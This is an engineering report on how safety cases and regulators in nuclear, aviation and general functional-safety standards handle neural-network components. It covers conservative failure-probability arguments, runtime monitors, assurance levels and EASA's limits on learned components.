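In Assurance 2.0, engineers still list the doubts about an argument but do not rely on the count. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "defeater" for a reason why an argument might be wrong, and they want the assurance case to record how the engineers dealt with each one. The engineers must either refute a defeater or show that the remaining risk is negligible. The number of doubts can still matter, since ten minor warnings from a static analyser might be acceptable when a hundred would not be.

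Engineers first aim for an *indefeasible* argument, one that no credible new information would overturn. They calculate probabilities only after that, mainly to compare arguments or to decide where more evidence would be worth gathering. Bloomfield and Rushby (2026) kept this order when they revised their report in March.

### Turning doubt into a failure probability

A plant-wide risk calculation needs a single failure probability for each component. An engineer who is 90% confident that the network's probability of failure on demand is 10⁻⁴ or lower might enter 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻³ to be safe. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) worked out when this kind of reasoning is justified. They had seen similar reasoning during the assessment of the Sizewell B reactor.

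Suppose an expert has doubt *x* that the pfd is *y* or better, and can say nothing more:

1. With probability 1 − *x*, the claim is true. The worst pfd it allows is *y*.
2. With probability *x*, the claim is false. The worst possible pfd is then 1, so the system fails on every demand.
3. The probability of failure on the next demand is therefore at most (1 − *x*)*y* + *x*, which equals *x* + *y* − *xy*.

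For the network, *x* = 0.1 and *y* = 10⁻⁴, so the safe figure to enter is just over 0.1. The doubt swamps the claim. To justify entering 10⁻³, the engineer would need a doubt of no more than

(10⁻³ − 10⁻⁴) / (1 − 10⁻⁴) ≈ 0.0009,

or about 99.91% confidence that the pfd is 10⁻⁴ or better. With *y* set to zero, the formula gives the limit already used for the verified core.

Bishop and colleagues agree that this is too pessimistic to be much use by itself. It supposes that if the claim is false, the system always fails, and a single successful demand rules that out. They show how quickly tests help an expert who starts with 99% confidence in a pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁴:

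| Demands without failure | Worst-case probability of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 |

These tests must represent real use, and the testers must recognise every failure. The figure never falls below the original 5 × 10⁻⁴, however many demands the system passes, because the expert has expressed no belief in a lower probability of failure on demand (pfd).

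An expert who also thinks the system may have no faults at all can justify a lower worst case. If the expert above puts that probability at 90%, 500 demands without failure bring the worst case down to about 4 × 10⁻⁵. A proof and tests of the *same* component therefore work well together. On the SRI International page, Rushby describes a related result: with 90% confidence that a system has no faults, *m* demands without failure justify reasonable confidence in about another 10*m* demands, but without that prior confidence, they barely justify another *m*. This could help the drum-store core but not the network.

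### When a second argument lowers confidence

A "multi-legged" argument has two or more separate lines of support for one claim. *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses a Bayesian network to study a two-legged argument that a program's probability of failure on demand is 10⁻³ or lower. One leg is successful testing and the other is successful formal verification. The tests could mislead if the "oracle", which judges whether each answer is right, was faulty, and the verification could mislead if the specification was wrong.

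Under one set of assumptions, each leg of the argument left a doubt of 0.12 on its own, and the two together left 0.045. That is a substantial improvement, but multiplying the two doubts would have given 0.014.

With different assumptions, adding the verification made things worse:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 0.800 |
| Verification only | 0.966 |
| 10,006 tests without failure | 0.9996 |
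| Both | 0.967 |

This happens because the expert in the second example thinks that even a program with a correct specification has only about a 1% chance of being perfect. If the specification is correct, the verifier almost never passes an imperfect program, so verification should rarely succeed. But in the model, verification always succeeds if the specification is wrong. A successful verification therefore raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. In this expert's view, a wrong specification almost always comes with a faulty oracle, so the test results lose much of their value too.

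Littlewood and Wright caution that some of these beliefs look unrealistic, such as the expert's initial near-certainty that the specification was correct. They don't claim that real experts would run into the problem, and they found no case in which adding tests to a successful verification lowered confidence. For the drum-store core, the practical risk is that the same engineers state the property to be proved and decide which test results count as correct. If they have misunderstood what the robot should do near a person, the proof and the tests will both support the wrong behaviour. Giving the two jobs to different people would help, unless they rely on the same misleading document.

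### The case for the weakest link

The philosopher John Pollock defended the weakest-link rule in his work on defeasible reasoning, reasoning that new information can overturn. On his account, a conclusion that follows logically from several premises is as well justified as the least justified of them.

Pollock objected to treating justification as a probability. If it were one, someone could have good reason to believe each of a hundred premises but no good reason to believe what obviously follows from them, and long, careful deductions would be worthless. He also pointed out that a mathematical theorem has a probability of 1 even before anyone proves it, so its probability cannot measure how well anyone has justified it. Similarly, whether the drum-store core's program has the property is a matter of logic, and the model checker changes the engineers' reason to believe it.

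Because the rule needs only a ranking, it also works with grades such as "high" and "medium" when nobody can justify a number. It would have exposed Graydon and Holloway's hidden weak evidence, since one claim with support of 0.05 would have reduced confidence in the whole argument to 0.05, however many strong claims surrounded it.

However, the weakest-link rule does not account for how small doubts accumulate. If an argument needs a hundred independent claims and each has a confidence of 0.99, the chance that they are all true is only 37%, but the rule still gives the conclusion a confidence of 0.99. Pollock might reply that accepting the conclusion is reasonable, but an operator deciding whether people can work near a robot also needs to know how likely it is that something in the argument is wrong.

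A developer can exploit this weakness by splitting the least certain claim. Suppose that claim has a doubt of 10%, and the developer splits it into two claims with a doubt of 5% each. If no other claim has a doubt above 5%, the weakest-link confidence rises from 0.90 to 0.95 without any new evidence. The confidence computed from the sum of doubts stays at 0.90.

The rule is also wrong for separate lines of support. Pollock held that a conclusion supported by several independent arguments is only as strong as the best one. But in Littlewood and Wright's first example, two argument legs with equal doubts were much better than either alone.

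When an argument needs all its claims to be true, engineers can report both Fréchet bounds instead of choosing a single rule for combining confidence. In the seven-claim argument, the bounds are 0.65 and 0.90. If more tests raised confidence in the miss-rate claim from 0.90 to 0.99, the bounds would rise to 0.74 and 0.95. The five connecting claims would then account for nearly all the remaining doubt, so further tests of the miss rate would hardly reduce it.

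## What have nuclear regulators said about relying on the neural component?

Since 2023, nuclear regulators and their advisers have largely agreed that nobody can yet reliably estimate a neural component's failure rate. Where a failure could do serious harm, they therefore advise the operator to assume that the component fails and show that the rest of the system is still safe. Anderson treated the pond robot's classifier this way. The advice comes from workshops, discussion papers and commissioned research, none of which is a formal regulatory position.

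### Why the two legs don't fit a neural network

The nearest thing to a settled policy is the much older two-legged approach of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which combines production excellence with independent confidence building. The approach came out of the licensing of Sizewell B's computer-based protection system and is now official guidance for ONR's inspectors. It applies to neural networks because they run on computers.

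In 2021, Adelard reviewed whether ONR's rules suited machine learning. According to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), the review found that the main safety principles were sound, but that the guidance beneath them had to be interpreted before anyone could apply it to AI. Adelard returned to the subject for ONR in March with *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which explains why a neural network weakens both legs.

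Production excellence works for ordinary software because engineers can trace each requirement to a piece of the design, and each stage of development removes faults left by the one before. Training a neural network doesn't link requirements to parts of the design in this way, and retraining it to correct one error may introduce others. Good practice is also hard to define while the methods keep changing.

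Independent confidence building is also weaker, because it has to rely mostly on tests of the trained network. Testers of ordinary software check the boundary values and infer what happens in between, but that inference doesn't hold for a neural network, which can go wrong far from any boundary.

Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently reach the reliability of conventional software. This is a strong argument against claiming a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴, but a weaker one against claiming 10⁻². About 300 independent and representative trials without a failure would support a pfd of 10⁻² at 95% confidence. This testing would not require tracing a requirement through the network's weights, and its main difficulty would be getting representative trials.

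A companion report, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), suggests that ONR consider replacing the two legs with finer-grained claims, arguments and evidence, and with arguments about particular properties. In the drum store, this might mean separate claims about the training images and the miss rate in dim light, instead of one judgement about how well the developers built the network. Adelard puts the industry early in the first of three phases. It expects regulators to accept the first low-integrity systems with AI components during the second phase, which covers the next one to five years.

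### The glovebox workshops

A regulatory sandbox lets companies and regulators work through a proposal together before anyone has to decide on it. ONR ran one in 2023 with the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive substances on nuclear sites. Their report, *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, describes two proposals, one for finding defects in plant structures and one for a robotic glovebox like the one in the SACE study. Adelard wrote a mock safety case for the participants to critique.

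Technicians process the highly radioactive material in the glovebox by hand. The participants considered two ways to use AI. In one, a person would steer the robot arms remotely, and the AI would push back through the controls to prevent a collision. In the other, the robot would carry out whole tasks by itself while a person supervised from a distance. The main hazards were a leak and harm to the operator.

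The participants did not think anyone could yet make a numerical claim about the AI component. They pointed to failed attempts to give AI a safety integrity level (SIL) and feared that giving it reliability figures could "drive the wrong behaviours". One risk is that developers adjust the tests until the network reaches its target.

They looked for safety in the rest of the design instead. The most important change was to replace the glovebox with a containment that could withstand any force the arm might exert in a fault. If the arm cannot break the containment, the leak hazard no longer depends on how often the network misjudges a movement. Other options were to use a weaker arm or have a conventional system confirm each movement. If the AI failed, the robot would enter a safe state and leave the operator enough time to decide what to do.

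However, robots of this kind may build up many hours of industrial use, and the participants thought this record could support production excellence for lower reliability claims. This is hard to reconcile with a ban on reliability figures for the AI component, unless the figure applies to the whole robot doing a particular job.

The general findings for both proposals include the advice to set the probability of an AI failure to 1 where its consequences could be significant, until someone develops a way to assess the uncertainty. ONR already limits any computer-based system without a robust justification to a pfd of about 0.3, so this advice is less drastic than it looks. However, a conventional program can be assigned a lower pfd, down to 10⁻⁴, through the two legs, while the participants saw no such route for a network.

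The other findings limit how a network may change. Developers should lock it before use, and anyone who moves it to a new task should assume the old training data are inadequate unless they can show otherwise. The participants thought a network that keeps learning could serve as a non-safety aid, but doubted that anyone could justify it for a safety task. Such a network would also be hard to reconcile with the site licence conditions on modifications and operating instructions.

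At a separate workshop on plant data, the answer depended on a structure's safety significance. Machine learning could inform automated processes for structures of low significance. For those of the highest significance, ONR thought it would be difficult to use machine learning as the main argument, though it might still help engineers understand the safety margins.

### Four regions

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then joined ONR in writing *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). It sets out shared principles that the three regulators describe as neither requirements nor guidance. If one of them accepts a use of AI, the others may still reject a similar one.

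The regulators sort uses of AI into four regions:

| | AI informs or assists people | AI acts with little or no supervision |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little effect on safety** | Region 1: the most freedom to use AI | Region 2: less time for people to step in, so maintaining the AI matters more |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | Region 3: people can check the output before using it, and must do so rigorously | Region 4: people may not be able to check in time, so either the AI works or something more robust limits the harm |

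The drum-store robot is in region 4 if people work near it, because nobody can check each camera image before the robot moves. The regions do not give a failure rate. CNSC, ONR and NRC state that no method exists for calculating how likely an AI component within a system is to fail, so any integrity may have to come from the architecture around the component.

The regulators recommend pairing AI with the simplest possible technology, so that an unknown failure of the AI does no harm. They also want several independent layers of defence, so that safety doesn't depend entirely on any one of them. They expect the use of AI to be very hard to justify where its failure would have severe consequences that conventional equipment cannot prevent.

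One of their examples shows how an AI system with no safety function can still affect safety. Suppose it analyses maintenance records for a reactor's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, and the reactor shuts down in response. The reactor's protection system therefore has to act more often, even though it does not use the AI's output.

### Is a hand-written core AI?

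CNSC, ONR and NRC define AI as technologies that can learn from data or experience to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. They distinguish it from automation, which follows rules set in advance, as when a reactor shuts down because a measurement has passed its limit. By this definition, the drum-store agent is automation, even if it looks autonomous, because it only applies four rules that a programmer wrote.

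This helps the developers of a hybrid robot, who could justify the core using existing software standards and the two-legged approach, and seek credit for it as they would for any other program. The whole robot would still be an AI system, because the regulators use that term for any system with a learned component.

Adelard uses a broader definition of AI, which counts expert systems and decision trees as "symbolic" AI. An inspector who combined this definition with the advice to assume failure would give no credit to a core that engineers had proved correct. That would be a mistake, because the reasons for distrusting a neural network do not apply to a core whose behaviour is not learned from data.

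Some components are harder to classify as AI or non-AI. Engineers can read every branch of a decision tree, but if its thresholds come from training data, the tree may correctly implement rules that are wrong. Explaining where a component's behaviour comes from, and what people can check about it, would help a safety case more than arguing over whether the component is AI.

### Monitors around the network

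Adelard describes three claims that an operator could make about an AI component:

- The system can tolerate its failures, because no possible output creates a hazard.
- Its failures could create a hazard, but other equipment or people prevent this.
- Its failures could create a hazard, but the AI prevents larger risks, and the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

To make the tolerance claim, engineers need a limit on every possible output, such as a mechanical stop on a valve. Adelard points out that a random number generator with the same limits would be equally safe, so the operator also has to explain why the AI is better than something simpler.

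The claim about prevention often relies on monitors, of which there are three kinds:

| Monitor | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether conditions and inputs are ones the network can handle | Recognising an unfamiliar image may take another learned program |
| Health | The network's internal state or its confidence score | It depends on the network, and the score is not a probability of being right |
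| Behaviour | Whether the outputs stay within safe limits | Tight limits remove much of the benefit of using AI |

These monitors are designed around a *safe region*, where the system cannot cause the hazard, and an *effective region*, where tests and specifications indicate that the AI works properly. The normal operating envelope should lie inside both, and the monitors should intervene if the system leaves either.

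Suppose the drum-store network performs well when the light is above a certain level, and the robot is harmless below a certain speed. A robot that moves slowly through a dark aisle is outside the effective region but still safe. If it speeds up in the dark, it is outside both the effective region and the safe one. A light meter and a speed limiter could detect this without any learned software. Adelard similarly suggests installing extra lighting and monitoring its level instead of using a program to judge whether an image is too dark.

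The weak point is that nobody can accurately define the boundary of the region where the network is effective. The network may also have isolated failures well inside that region. A light meter would not detect that the staff had changed to grey overalls, and Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect inputs unlike the training data.

After a monitor intervenes, control usually passes to a person, because a conventional backup can seldom do the network's job. If it could, the operator would probably have used it in the first place. The person needs time to notice the problem, understand it and act. The drum-store robot is an easier case because it can stop and wait.

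In one arrangement in the route map, a neural network makes the decisions, and a decision tree or a set of rules cross-checks them for safety. This is close to using a symbolic core as a guard. Adelard proposes it for systems that are hard to monitor fully but whose failures have tolerable consequences, for example because a safe state exists. Like any guard, the decision tree or rules would need their own information about the world.

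A network's output is easier to check when it is a plan than when it is an interpretation of a scene. A network could generate a sequence of arm movements, and a conventional program could simulate it and reject it if the arm would hit anything. The network could then fail often without causing harm, provided the simulation matches the real glovebox.

### The 2026 trials

The sandbox that ONR completed in March 2026 went further than the 2023 pilot because the companies brought more detailed designs. All the designs used networks that were trained on labelled images and not changed afterwards.

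Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C want to use neural networks to inspect radiographs of welds. One network would separate radiographs with defects from those without, and a second would decide which defects need action. A radiographer would review every defect judged to need action, but only a sample of the cleared radiographs. The target is the current industry standard of a 90% probability of detecting a defect that needs action, with 95% confidence.

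That is a numerical claim about a neural component, which the glovebox participants had thought impossible, but it is a modest one. By the rule for failure-free tests, supporting it would require testing on 29 independent defects and detecting them all. Even 29 may be hard to find because good welders produce few defects, so the developers may need artificial images or images from elsewhere. They also train and test the networks without any pictures of normal welds, so the tests cannot measure how often the system would raise a false alarm.

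Here the argument does rely on the network. Suppose it wrongly clears 100 of 1,000 radiographs that show serious defects. If the radiographer checks a 5% sample of the cleared films, about 95 of the defects will get past this stage. Plant safety then depends on later layers of protection. ONR describes the design as part of a defence in depth, in which independent layers would all have to fail before any harm occurred.

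Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, which decommissions nuclear sites, brought two proposals for using neural networks to handle waste. In one, a network would help judge how runny a sludge is from videos of falling drops, and qualified staff would decide how far to fill the container. In the other, a network would pick out particular items of waste, which people now do by eye. The manual process puts no waste in the wrong category, and the companies want to keep it that way, but the network's detection performance is only about 80%.

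A gamma detector then measures the radioactivity of the items the network identified. If it measures only those items, it can correct a false identification but won't find items the network missed. To catch both kinds of error, it would also have to scan the rest of the waste. A safety case therefore has to specify which of the network's errors the check can catch, and "a second, non-AI check" is too vague to do that.

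ONR found no fundamental reason why these proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, though this would depend on each proposal's detailed design. It also reported early signs that a suitable architecture could make some systems with AI demonstrably safe. Operators could begin with strict controls and relax them as they learned how often the network was wrong. The safety case could then gradually move away from assuming that the network fails, although ONR has not specified how much experience would justify a given level of reliance on it.

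ONR knows of few working examples of AI in nuclear installations, particularly in safety-related roles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has published a broad introduction to the subject, and in April 2026 it was still preparing a further document on safety and security.

### What zero credit protects and what it rules out

The main advantage of giving the network no credit is that the safety argument does not depend on facts that are hard to establish. The argument still holds if the network is retrained, the lamps are replaced or an attacker uses a sticker to fool the network, as long as the other protection still works. Nobody has to estimate how often the network and a backup sensor miss the same obstacle. Giving the classifier no credit had little downside for the pond robot, because the illustrative total stayed in the same SIL band either way.

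However, the assumption cannot apply to everything the network does. Anderson's whiskers have a target pfd of 10⁻⁴ and face at most two demands a year, so on average they would fail to prevent a collision at most once in 5,000 years. If the AI instead steered the boat at the wall once a minute for 200 hours a year, there would be 12,000 demands and an average of 1.2 collisions a year, even if the whiskers did not wear out. There must therefore be some limit on how often the AI places demands on a guard. The turbine example shows the same for a reactor's protection system.

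A robot reduces radiation doses only if it usually finishes the job without someone having to go in and fetch it. The operator therefore needs to use the network's measured performance when estimating the benefit, while still assuming that the network fails when assessing the harm it could do. Treating the two differently is reasonable because overestimating the time saved is usually less serious than overestimating protection from a collision.

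| Use of the network | If the network always fails | Is zero credit workable? |
|---|---|---|
| Guides an arm inside a containment that the arm cannot break | The arm does no useful work, but nothing leaks | Yes |
| Steers a boat that has an independent guard | The guard has to act constantly | Yes, with a limit on demands |
| Proposes plans that a conventional program checks | The program rejects every plan | Yes |
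| Prevents a larger risk that nothing else can | The larger risk remains | No |
| Is the only means of detecting people near a robot | The robot may hit someone | No |

The value of a proof about the symbolic core also depends on how the system is arranged. The pond robot's proof still holds even if the classifier fails on every demand (a pfd of 1). In the drum store, the same failure would leave the core with no information about people, so the proof would no longer help to protect them.

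The drum store's operator could work around this with a gate that cuts the robot's power whenever someone opens it. Safety would then not depend on the network detecting people, but nobody could work beside the robot. A rangefinder that stopped the robot near any object would allow people in, but would also keep the robot away from the drums it is there to inspect. Zero credit therefore rules out jobs where safety depends on the robot telling a person from a drum, unless something simpler can make that distinction, such as a radio tag that every worker has to wear.

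## How do aviation, space and general safety standards combine components of unequal assurance?

Safety standards usually rate a chain of components at the level of its lowest-rated member. They allow a higher claim, typically by one level, if two independent components would both have to fail for the system to fail. Few standards have firm rules for learned components yet. The clearest limit comes from Europe's aviation regulator, which allows them only up to the middle of the assurance scale. A learned component can still control a critical system if conventional equipment limits the harm it can do.

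### The lowest-rated element in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 rates each element of a safety function for random hardware faults and, separately, for design faults, including software faults. The second rating is called systematic capability (SC). A SIL 3 function needs elements rated SC 3 unless redundancy makes up for a lower rating.

For hardware in series, the standard contains an explicit weakest-link rule: the lowest-rated element sets the highest SIL that engineers may claim. Suppose the drum-store robot has a device that stops it at the end of the aisle and acts less than once a year:

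| Element | Highest SIL allowed | pfd |
|---|---|---|
| Position sensor | SIL 2 | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| Controller | SIL 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Brake | SIL 2 | 7 × 10⁻³ |
| Whole chain | SIL 2 | 1.15 × 10⁻² |

The rule allows SIL 2, but the engineers must also add up the failure probabilities, and the total is in the SIL 1 range. The weakest component therefore sets only the maximum SIL for the chain, and the actual SIL can be lower.

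Suppose the engineers add a second, complete stopping channel rated SIL 1, so that either channel can stop the robot. For hardware, they take the better channel's SIL and add one level for each fault the arrangement can tolerate, which gives SIL 3. The rule for design faults is stricter. Two independent SC 2 elements may count as SC 3, but engineers can use this step only once, so they can't reach SC 4 by combining more SC 2 elements. Pairing an SC 2 channel with an SC 1 channel still gives only SC 2, so the robot's stopping device would stay at SIL 2 until both channels reached SC 2.

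Engineers also have to justify the claim that the channels are independent by analysing shared causes of failure. If each channel has a pfd of 5 × 10⁻³ and 10% of its failures affect both channels, the pair's pfd is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is in the SIL 3 range. If 30% of failures are shared, the pair's pfd rises to about 1.5 × 10⁻³, which is only SIL 2 regardless of the ratings.

To use these rules for a neural network, someone would first have to assign it a systematic capability. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) looks for the standard's position in a table of software techniques, which marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. A developer who uses it must therefore justify the choice to the assessor. The standard's explanation of the entry mentions rules derived from specifications, so the entry fits a symbolic core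 better than a neural network. The paper proposes giving the learned component a share of the function's budget for dangerous failures. This requires an error rate weighted by how much each error matters, which is hard to estimate for images.

### Assurance levels in aircraft

Aircraft developers use ARP4754, SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (revision B, 2023). Each function gets a development assurance level from A to E according to the worst failure it could cause. Level A is for catastrophic failures, such as the loss of the aircraft, and B is for hazardous ones, which include the death of a few occupants. C is for major failures, D for minor ones and E for those with no effect on safety. Each piece of software or hardware then gets an item development assurance level (IDAL), which determines how rigorously engineers develop and check it. For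 software, the level does not imply a failure rate.

If an error in one item could cause a catastrophic failure by itself, the item needs level A. The exception is for failures that require errors in two or more independently developed members:

| Worst failure | Single member | Independent members, first option | Independent members, second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A, the others at C or above | Two at B, the others at C or above |
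| Hazardous | B | One at B, the others at D or above | Two at C, the others at D or above |

An additional member may need more than the minimum if an error in it could do serious harm alone.

ARP4754 distinguishes two kinds of independence. Functions are independent if they have different requirements, as when wheel brakes and reverse thrust are both used to slow an aircraft. Items are independent if different teams develop them in different ways, even from the same requirement. If two independent functions run on the same operating system, an error in that system could make both fail, so the operating system needs level A. For a catastrophic failure, the work that establishes the independence must also meet level A.

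A gain of one level is modest compared with the gain from multiplying two failure probabilities. This caution seems wise because Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs.

### When a proof can replace tests

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, normally requires tests based on the requirements and a measurement of how much of the code they exercise. Its supplement DO-333, published in 2011, lets developers use formal proof for some of this work, under three main conditions:

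- The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning.
- The method must be sound, so that it never reports a property as true when it might be false.
- The developers must state and justify every assumption.

A proof has no test coverage to measure, so developers show that it covers each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or leftover functions. If they prove a property of the source code, they also have to show that it holds for the compiled program. They still have to test the program on the real computer, because the proof relies on a model of it.

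Luckcuck and Farrell contrast aerospace, which has the DO-333 standard, with sectors where conversations with the regulator were only beginning. Under DO-333, the model-checking result for the drum-store agent could replace some tests of the agent's decisions. But the developers would have to justify AJPF's soundness, qualify it as a tool and address the difference between its virtual machine and the one on the robot.

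DO-333 gives credit only for the software that a proof covers, so a proof about a level A core cannot raise the assurance level of the network that supplies the core's beliefs.

### Bounding an untrusted function

ASTM F3269 comes from the standards organisation ASTM International. Its 2021 edition describes runtime assurance, which applies the same idea as the Simplex architecture to a "complex function" that engineers cannot assure by the usual methods. Besides the complex function, the design has four parts:

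1. An input manager checks the data that the safety equipment uses.
2. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with preset limits.
3. A switch disconnects the complex function when the monitor detects that a limit is near.
4. A recovery function takes over and brings the aircraft to a safe condition.

These four parts need the assurance level that the hazard requires. The complex function can have a lower level, although engineers still have to consider how often it will trigger a recovery. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system works on the same principle, with a human pilot in place of the complex function. The system takes over just before it is too late to pull up.

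The developers must set each limit so that it triggers early enough for the recovery to work. Like any guard, the monitor needs its own source of information. If it relied on the drum-store network to detect people, the network would need the same assurance level as the monitor.

### The general standards for AI

In January 2024, ISO/IEC published *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, known as TR 5469. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements. It observes that mature safety standards do not deal with AI and that some of them list its use as "explicitly forbidden". Adelard describes the report as an attempt to stay consistent with the terminology and systems approach of IEC 61508.

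TR 5469 first sorts uses of AI by their effect on safety:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make automatic decisions in a safety-related system | The only means of detecting people in the drum store |
| A2 | Works in a safety-related system without making such decisions | A diagnostic program that reports a worn brake |
| B1, B2 | Helps only during development | A language model that drafts code for the safety controller |
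| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The pond robot's AI under Method 1, which affects how often the whiskers act |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A label reader on a separate computer |

The report then sorts the technology itself into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing safety standards, but can do so only partly for Class II and not at all for Class III. A small hand-written core would probably be in Class I. An image classifier would be in Class II at best, because nobody can fully specify its behaviour in advance.

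Level D appeals to developers because the class then hardly matters. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) uses a learned model to show operators where leaking hydrogen may spread, while an independent, conventional system performs the emergency shutdown. The paper assigns the model to level D, which according to the paper also allows it to keep learning in use. However, operators who trust a wrong prediction might act too late and make a shutdown more likely. TR 5469's example of level C is a change in the demand rate on a safety system, so level C seems the safer classification unless the developers can show that operators' reactions don't have this effect.

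The successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification in several parts, meant to contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project entry, describes Part 1 as covering AI inside safety functions, conventional functions that protect AI systems, and AI used for development. According to BSI, Britain's standards body, the series applies to every type of AI unless it states otherwise, so it could cover a symbolic core as well as a network. The series isn't yet a rule that anyone can follow. Voting on the committee draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which adds examples, closed only in April 2026.

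### Europe's limit on learned components in aircraft

Issue 02 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, limits machine learning by item development assurance level (IDAL), which runs from A, the most stringent, to D. EASA will at first accept supervised learning, which uses labelled data, only if the "AI/ML constituents do not include IDAL A or B" items. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the limit is level D. EASA set these limits because it has little operating experience and developers do not yet have ways to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

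Another sentence restricts the use of redundancy: "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents". A constituent is the learned model plus the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. A developer therefore can't split a level C constituent into two networks and develop each to level D.

EASA's sentence is less clear when the second channel is outside the constituent. Suppose a hazardous failure requires both a neural obstacle detector and an independent conventional one to miss the same obstacle. ARP4754 would allow both detectors to be at level C, which is within EASA's limit for supervised learning. If EASA's sentence also rules out reductions based on equipment outside the constituent, the network would need level B, and EASA would not accept it. The words "within AI/ML constituents" suggest that the reduction to level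 C is allowed, but a developer would need to settle this with EASA before choosing the design.

Issue 02 is non-binding guidance for applicants. It covers systems that assist people or work under their oversight, so it would not apply to a fully autonomous robot, even a flying one.

#### Systems that mix learning and rules

In slides hosted by ICAO, EASA defines hybrid AI as a mixture of machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, and statistical methods. EASA included hybrids in its plans in 2023, but Issue 02 has no specific rules for them, though it does explain how to divide a system. The drum-store network and the code that turns its outputs into predicates would form an AI/ML constituent. The core, if it counts as ordinary software, would follow the existing standards, including DO-333. Each part would have its own kind of evidence, but the limit on the network would remain.

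Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and advanced automation. According to a personal essay, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA distinguishes in the proposal between a traditional program, whose hand-written rules engineers can trace, and a system whose reasoning engine draws its own inferences from a store of knowledge. The drum-store agent, with its four fixed rules, looks like the first kind. A Gwendolen agent can also contain logical rules for deriving new beliefs, and a large set of those could make it the second kind.

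The essay also describes a proposed exception for a "net safety benefit". If an AI system makes operations safer overall, its required assurance level could fall by one level, but not for the most catastrophic failures and never below a fixed minimum. This resembles Adelard's argument for AI that prevents larger risks. The reduction would account for the accidents a system prevents, but it would not be evidence that the learned component fails less often.

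#### From guidance to regulation

Binding rules are also still at the proposal stage. EASA published its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which responds to the EU's AI Act, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). It expects the proposed rules to maintain the current level of safety. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, take Issue 02 as the starting point. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with knowledge-based and hybrid systems to follow. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

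EASA has also suggested to other regulators that AI-based tools may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. If people rely on an output without such a check, the tool would need qualification in proportion to the risk. A program that proposes a maintenance plan could avoid qualification through such a check, but a network that detects people in real time could not unless something else detected them too.

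### The joint standard for machine learning

SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, are preparing a standard numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes a W-shaped process in which the first V covers design and validation, and the second covers implementation and verification on the target hardware. The process draws heavily on DO-178C and its hardware equivalent, DO-254. Regulators are expected to accept the standard as one way to comply with their rules.

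ED-324 is behind schedule. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, when slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) found that it was still a draft on 2 October, with a new target of 31 December. EUROCAE lists a working-group meeting for 7 December. The consultation notice described a standard for products "Implementing AI", but the current title mentions only machine learning, so the standard will probably not cover a symbolic core.

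### A network with a complete specification

One aviation project avoids much of the usual difficulty because a full list of correct answers exists for its network. Next-generation collision-avoidance systems use huge tables that give the best advice for each encounter between two aircraft. Even a heavily reduced version of one table takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can approximate the table in far less space, but some of its answers will be wrong.

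Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compare the network with the original table at every grid point and store each point where they disagree in a small lookup table. The system checks the lookup table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the data on their own. With the lookup table, the system always matches the original table at the grid points, and in the horizontal case it takes up almost a thousand times less space.

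The result doesn't depend on an estimate of the network's failure rate, because a worse network only requires a larger lookup table. But the check covers only the grid points, and real encounters fall between them. The researchers also used simplified systems, whose tables are up to four orders of magnitude smaller than the real ones. The method wouldn't work for the drum-store camera, because nobody has a table of the right answer for every picture.

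It also shows a drawback of EASA's limit, which depends on the assurance level rather than the strength of the evidence. If a collision-avoidance function needs level A or B, Issue 02 would exclude the network even if someone had checked all its answers. For ordinary networks, the limit is closer to what developers have achieved. Christensen and colleagues cite work on runway signs and other selected applications that made machine learning compatible with conventional assurance up to level C.

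### Space agencies

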